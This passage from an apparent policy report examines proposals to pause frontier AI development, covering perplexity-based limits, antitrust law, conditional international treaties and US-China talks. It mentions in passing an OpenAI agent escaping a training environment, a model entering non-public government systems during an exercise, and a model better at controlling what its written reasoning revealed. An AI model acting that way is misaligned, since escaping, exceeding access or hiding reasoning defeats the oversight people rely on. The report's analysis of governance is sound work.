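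The two companies' numbers aren't comparable either, because each measures loss on its own code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that outsiders can compare how steeply the curves fall but can't tell which company is ahead. A common limit of 0.70 would therefore limit capability differently at OpenAI and Anthropic. An independent evaluator could test every company's models on the same secret text, but the companies would have to give it access.

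Kaplan preferred to combine several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how much AI research AI does by itself, how well people oversee it, and how companies divide their computing power. These measures are closer than perplexity to what people fear, but they are harder to turn into one agreed number. Anthropic, for example, struggled to decide whether it had met its own research threshold.

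Pachocki had conceded some of these points before Kaplan wrote, acknowledging that step-by-step reasoning can make a model much more useful without lowering its perplexity, and that companies use different test data. He had also suggested basing limits on perplexity together with other measurements, so Kaplan's objections apply mainly to using perplexity alone. In an interview published on 7 December, Pachocki was still calling for an agreed limit, saying "We must establish a stopping point".

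The disagreement seems narrower than the headlines suggested. A company could use a falling loss to decide when to begin more expensive tests, and the results of those tests could determine whether it must stop. Perplexity is best suited to this role, though it wouldn't help with a model that became dangerous entirely through later training.

### Why competitors may hesitate

AI companies might each prefer that everyone slow down, but none wants to do it alone. In July, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Constantin reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost", after one of its agents escaped a training environment in September. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, in a statement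 quoted in a Lawfare article on coordinated pauses. Such an offer has little effect until someone can verify what the other developers are doing.

Even companies that trusted each other would have a problem with American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors because a promise not to improve a product can hurt customers much as a promise to raise its price does. On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the case rests largely on the events of 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed.

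Public support for an idea is not a binding agreement, and the plaintiffs may fail to prove that one exists. A signed limit on capability would be much easier to prove. The companies would presumably defend it on grounds of safety, but the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, when an engineers' association argued that it had to stop its members from competing on price because such competition would lead to unsafe buildings. AI companies could answer that their agreement concerned safety directly, but few general counsels would want to be the first to test that argument.

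The plaintiffs accept that any company may decide on its own to slow down. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". This distinction matters for Pachocki's proposal, under which each company could adopt the limit individually. A company that adopts the limit whatever its rivals do is probably legally safe, but it may fall behind. Adopting it only because rivals have promised to do the same protects the company from falling behind but makes it look more like a party to an agreement.

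Amodei foresaw the difficulty and wanted the US government to mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them, with a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. They may both be right, since companies can share research on monitoring with little legal risk, but jointly deciding to stop training is far riskier. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter cooperation even when it is demonstrably beneficial. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from regulators.

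A legal limit would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law haven't made a private deal. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But a private agreement was attractive partly because companies might reach one sooner than Congress would pass a law.

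### What the companies would have to predict

A loss limit doesn't specify a date, but whoever sets it has to predict which abilities will appear at which loss. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would accompany the scores OpenAI published. Pachocki expects new abilities at 0.68–0.70, but there are no tests yet for some of them. A limit of 0.70 could turn out to be far too strict or already too late.

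Past scores may be a poor guide because every text has some unpredictability that no model can remove, and nobody knows how much. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the model's remaining error. If the lowest possible loss is 0.20, the same step would remove only a seventh. Pachocki warns that small improvements near the minimum could bring large gains in ability. Ord also worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of how it was measured. OpenAI admits that the amount of test data is small.

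The companies would also have to predict how long safeguards will take. OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply during 2026. Anyone extrapolating the earlier trend would have greatly overestimated the time available. Suppose the loss now falls by 0.14 a year, roughly the drop from GPT-5.2 to the model that scored 0.76, and companies agree to stop at 0.70. They should have started building adequate monitoring at 0.84 if it takes a year, or at 0.77 if it takes six months, and OpenAI has passed both levels.

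If safeguards were late, companies would wait at the limit until they were ready, so the delay alone wouldn't make this scheme fail. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at that pace, so if monitoring took a year to develop, companies would wait seven months. If it took three years, they would wait more than two and a half. Pachocki himself expects safety research to lag behind pretraining, which could see a burst of breakthroughs as early as 2027. Monitoring may also get harder as models improve, since Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. OpenAI has shown that it will hold back its largest training run for a few weeks, but Anthropic abandoned its own promise when the likely pause had grown to years. Companies therefore need to know roughly how long the wait would be before they can tell whether they would keep a promise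 to stop at this limit.

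## International agreements that would begin at a capability threshold

An American law could hold OpenAI and Anthropic to the same limit, but it couldn't bind a developer in Shanghai. Governments competing over AI face much the same problem as the companies, since each might accept a limit if it could be sure its rival had too. To get around this, some researchers propose a conditional treaty. Countries would sign it now, while the restrictions still seem distant, and the restrictions would take effect only when models came close to a stated level of danger.

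### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed such a treaty in Time in late 2024. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Public AI safety institutes would set that threshold. Training could continue for single-purpose systems, such as those for climate modelling, and for more general systems if their developers showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below a limit such as 0.002% a year.

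The Observatory borrowed that figure, one in 50,000, from nuclear reactors. Reactor engineers can estimate such small risks from decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable data for AI. If trouble-free operation were the only evidence, a regulator would need about 150,000 years of it, in total across similar models, to be 95% confident that the risk was that low.

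A longer version followed a few months later. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed earlier proposals and then set out terms for the treaty:

1. The safety institutes choose a training-compute threshold. Every model above it comes under the treaty, ideally including military ones.
2. The institutes or other public bodies test these models during development, with access to their inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management.
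3. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the governments that signed must make sure its development pauses.
4. Governments check on each other by tracking chip sales, watching for data centres from satellites and inspecting sites.

The compute threshold only determines which models the institutes examine, and the pause depends on the institutes' judgement. The thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Today's leading models probably exceed all of them, so testing would start as soon as the treaty took effect.

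It is less clear who could credibly declare a model too dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues note that, because of secrecy, an institute may be able to run the deepest tests only on models from its own country. American officials would then judge American models and Chinese officials Chinese ones, and each side would have to trust the other's results. China had no official national institute in early 2025, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. The institutes are independent of companies but not of governments, though the article in Time called them independent because they are public bodies. The White House has already stopped America's institute from publishing its results. A government whose companies were ahead would have even more reason to interfere if the results could trigger a pause.

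The wording of the pause is also unclear about what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", which suggests that development should stop if the institutes are unsure. But the pause is required only if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that development could continue. For months, Anthropic could not show either that its models were dangerous in biology or that they were safe. If most future results are also inconclusive, the choice between these two wordings matters more than the level of the threshold.

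### Seoul, the red lines and a ban from the start

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, had already made a similar promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company that changed them. Anthropic was still a signatory when it dropped its pause commitment in 2026.

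At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union, but not China, said they would work on shared thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They produced none there, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable limits for AI, with strong enforcement. More than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, signed it in September 2025. Its supporters suggested possible limits, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons or copy itself without human control. The limits would have no fixed start date and would apply whenever AI became capable of crossing them.

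By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement and showed no sign of doing so within the month. On 19 November, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The deadline may have helped draw attention to the idea, but governments had no reason to fear missing it.

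The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict training and research from the start rather than once models reach a capability threshold. The reason appears in a related draft treaty, quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which would ban activities that materially advance towards superintelligence "due to the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI". A threshold cannot be set just below the dangerous level of capability if nobody knows where that level is.

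| Proposal | Who would be bound | What starts the restrictions | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | Each company's own threshold | Voluntary, with no penalties |
| Red lines call | Governments that agree | AI crossing a line | No agreement |
| Conditional treaty | States, including the US and China | A finding of unacceptable risk | Proposal only |
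| MIRI's draft | States, including major powers | The agreement taking effect | Proposal only |

### What the United States and China have discussed

The US and Chinese governments talked about AI several times in 2026, but they have announced nothing about a capability level at which either would stop. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in May to start a dialogue, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, held the first session in New York in September. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). In the same week, Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

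Days later the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. In the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), China calls the subject "AI", while the United States calls it "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred name for AI.

The channel has a trigger of a sort, since a government is supposed to use it after a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of which incidents qualify, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It also reports a warning from the political scientist Christopher LaRoche that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. This could easily happen, because in June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of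 an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. If the model had got into a Chinese ministry's computers instead, officials in Beijing would have needed to know very quickly whether anyone had sent it.

In November Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be useful for a conditional treaty, because each side would have to trust the other's tests. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent instead announced that the leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 statement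 by Xi and President Biden about human control of nuclear weapons, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries until then.

A rule about military decisions makes sense on every timeline because it limits what people let AI do, not how capable AI becomes. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that by late November neither government had explained how the rule would work in practice. Bessent also said that American companies needed to keep their technological lead, which is the goal most likely to prevent an agreement to stop developing more capable AI.

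### Signing early and leaving late

Supporters of conditional treaties have a good argument for negotiating years ahead. A state that doesn't know whether it will lead or trail when AI becomes dangerous has a reason to want rules that protect whoever is behind. Once it knows it is leading, it will see the same rules as a sacrifice.

Suppose two states are considering a treaty that would restrict AI at a threshold. The invented scores below show how much each outcome would be worth to them:

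| Outcome | To the leader | To the trailing state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the treaty | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| No treaty, and both race | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Both sign, but the leader leaves at the threshold | 8 | −1 | 3.5 |

A state with an even chance of leading expects a payoff of 4 without a treaty and 6 with one that both states keep, so it should sign. If its chance of leading is p, it expects 7p + (1 − p), or 1 + 6p, without a treaty. It should therefore sign if p is below five-sixths, or about 83%, and refuse if p is higher.

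Once models reach the threshold, the leader does better by leaving the treaty, which gives it 8, than by staying, which gives it 6. Leaving is even better for the leader than if nobody had signed, because its rival has planned for restraint and may need months to react. The treaty is therefore easiest to sign while it has little effect, and the leader is most tempted to abandon it just when it is needed most.

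North Korea did something like this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1985, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Other countries had plenty of warning and still didn't prevent the test.

A state may still want to sign a treaty that it expects the leader to be tempted to leave. If q is the chance that the leader stays, signing is worth 6q + 3.5(1 − q) to a state that doesn't know whether it will be the leader. This is more than the 4 it expects without a treaty if q is above 20%. A fairly unreliable treaty can therefore still attract signatures, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of whether the leader will stay.

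The leader's score of 8 for leaving also depends on its being able to control what it builds. Suppose leaving brings a probability c of a catastrophe that the leader scores at −100. Leaving is then worth 8(1 − c) − 100c, which falls below 6 once c is above about 1.9%. This risk is the best reason to hope the treaty would hold, because the institutes are supposed to call for a pause when the risk is growing. The article in Time made a similar assumption when it argued that powerful countries, having signed, would want to verify each other's compliance and stop others from building uncontrollable AI. But a leader that thinks the institutes are too cautious, or suspects that its rival is influencing them, will use its own estimate of c.

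Other countries could also penalize leaving the agreement. Scholefield and colleagues describe a scheme in which an international body would certify countries that follow its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. A penalty worth more than 2 would keep the leader in. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share of AI's benefits the most promising incentives, partly because research found that past treaties worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement. But sanctions might not deter a government that expected superintelligence to make it rich within a year.

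The argument for signing early also depends on how uncertain the outcome of the race still is. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and 10% is in China. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. An American official who expects transformative AI by 2028 may already be more than 83% sure of leading. An official who expects it in 2040 can't be that sure, because Chinese chipmakers may have caught up by then. So although the treaty is meant for any timeline, people who expect a long one are easier to persuade.

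Countries that have little chance of leading in AI might sign a treaty that promised them access to it, but they would probably see one that only restricted training as a way to keep them behind. China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026, with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, one of its founders, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

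### When a treaty takes effect

A conditional treaty does nothing if models reach its capability threshold before the treaty comes into force. States have handled entry into force in very different ways.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996. It takes effect only after 44 named states ratify it, all of which had nuclear reactors at the time, and nine of them haven't. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed without ratifying, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. President Clinton signed for the United States in 1996, but the Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. More than 170 other countries have ratified, but any one of the nine can keep the treaty from taking effect.

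There was good reason to name those states, since a test ban that left out the countries able to build bombs would achieve little. An AI treaty would likewise achieve little without the United States and China, so its drafters can't avoid giving those two countries a veto, but they could avoid giving one to 42 others.

The Paris Agreement on climate change, adopted in December 2015, set a condition for taking effect that named no country. It would take effect 30 days after at least 55 parties, producing at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, had joined. China and the United States, with about 38% of emissions, joined at the same time in September 2016, and the agreement was in force by 4 November. A similar rule for AI might use shares of computing power, but it would work less well. The United States alone would meet a 55% threshold. All countries other than China have about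 90% of computing power, so drafters would have to set the threshold above that to make China's membership necessary, and a threshold that high would have little advantage over naming China.

The Paris Agreement also shows how easily a large country can leave. A member can give notice three years after the agreement takes effect, and its departure becomes final a year later. The United States has left twice. A year's notice is reasonable for a climate treaty, but if AI abilities double every 4.3 months, they grow nearly sevenfold in a year. A leading country that was willing to abandon an AI treaty would lose a great deal by waiting out the notice period, so it probably would not wait.

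The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is the most encouraging precedent for changing a treaty's limits. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. As evidence of the damage grew, they changed the target to a complete phase-out by 2000, and then by 1996 for richer countries. They could move quickly because a two-thirds majority can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list. Such an adjustment binds every member six months after formal notice, without new ratifications. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

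An AI treaty could treat a change to its compute threshold as an adjustment and a new kind of restriction, such as a limit on the computing power used to answer questions, as an amendment. MIRI's draft could accommodate this approach, since MIRI describes its numerical thresholds as best guesses and suggests that a real agreement might keep such details out of the main text, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with the rules for nuclear inspections. But some of the researchers in the review by Scholefield and colleagues want to revise the threshold every couple of months, much more often than the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure allows. The United States and China would probably also refuse to let a majority of other countries set limits on their AI, in which case both would have to agree to each change.

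The ozone negotiators also had an advantage because manufacturers could measure how much of a chemical they made and could soon sell substitutes. AI companies have no similar substitute to offer customers who want a more capable model.

### Inspecting before the trigger

The nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network works even though the treaty is not in force. Signatories have spent three decades building more than 300 stations that monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. However, inspectors can't visit a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect.

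Remote methods of verifying compliance with an AI agreement provide the least information. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible method, followed by satellite and other remote monitoring, site inspections, and finally devices built into the chips. Inspectors can use satellites to find a data centre and estimate its power use, but not to measure the capabilities of the model inside. Because the pause depends on those capabilities, governments would need to agree in advance on how foreign testers could examine a rival's best model without learning how to copy it.

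Some of this work has to start before the danger is close. Inspectors who started tracking chips in 2030 would have to find every chip already smuggled into China, as well as the new ones. Chips that report their own location or use need further research, and governments might have to replace or refit chips already in use.

Suppose an adequate inspection system would take five years to build, and the danger begins when models can complete projects that take an expert a working month. Under the lead-time rule, if the length of tasks models can complete doubles every seven months, governments should start work on inspections when models can do tasks that take an expert about 25 minutes. If it doubles every 4.3 months, they should start at about 36 seconds. Models had passed both levels by May 2026, so governments are already late in either case.

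Most of the preparation for a conditional treaty has to happen before its restrictions take effect. Countries would have to pay for inspectors, chip registers and testing staff before anyone knew when a pause would be needed. The nuclear test-ban network costs its members roughly $130 million a year, which is small compared with what one AI company spends on computing. Access would probably be a bigger obstacle than money. At the Security Council in September, Amodei suggested beginning with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's promises, and after that a global alert system. This order makes sense because inspectors could practise on promises that are easy to keep, but it depends on having enough time to complete each stage before starting the next.

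### The case for restrictions now

People who want limits from the start reply that a threshold is only useful if someone notices in time that a model has crossed it. OpenAI noticed Astra's hacking ability late, despite having far better access than an international inspector would, and a future model might hide what it can do. The article in Time conceded that a breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, might bring human-level AI after only a few months of training. It used this possibility to argue for signing a conditional treaty soon, but the same possibility is a reason to doubt that institutes testing at intervals would catch the change.

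Suppose restricting AI now would sacrifice 5 units of medicine, science and growth if a conditional treaty would have worked anyway, and would prevent a loss of 50 if the institutes would have noticed too late. Immediate restrictions are better if the chance of noticing too late is above the break-even probability of 5/55, or about 9%. After the experience with Astra, a figure well above 9% is easy to defend. Someone who thinks the danger is decades away would expect restricting now to sacrifice much more, perhaps 50 units, which would raise the break-even probability to 50%.

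The supporters of a ban still have to explain why governments would sign one. A conditional treaty appeals partly because a government can accept it without believing that the danger is near. MIRI addresses its draft to governments that already recognise the danger of superintelligence, and the present American administration doesn't seem to. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* examines the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers. It finds that the book argues much more fully for the danger itself than for a treaty as the best remedy or for acting now. Even an effective ban would protect nobody if no government signed it, though a conditional treaty could also go unsigned.

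An immediate ban needs inspectors as much as a conditional treaty does. Countries would have to trust each other for the years it takes to build an inspection system. The advantage of the ban is that countries that obeyed it would not make their models more capable during those years, whereas under a conditional treaty models would keep improving while the inspectors learned their job.

The Montreal Protocol is a model for a possible compromise. Its first limits were modest and began in 1989, before any country had given up CFCs, and governments tightened them once they had the institutions to do so. An AI treaty could likewise begin with compulsory reporting, mutual inspection and a high ceiling on training compute, and lower the ceiling if tests or incidents justified it. Signatories would get practice at complying before compliance became burdensome, and a country that cheated on the high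 ceiling would reveal early that it couldn't be trusted with a lower one.

Drafters could also reduce the danger of noticing too late by reversing the burden of proof. A model above the ceiling could go ahead only after the institutes agreed that it was safe enough, so an ambiguous result would mean waiting. This rule would have stopped some of Anthropic's recent models, at least until better evidence arrived. It would also let each country's testers hold back the other country's companies by refusing to be convinced.
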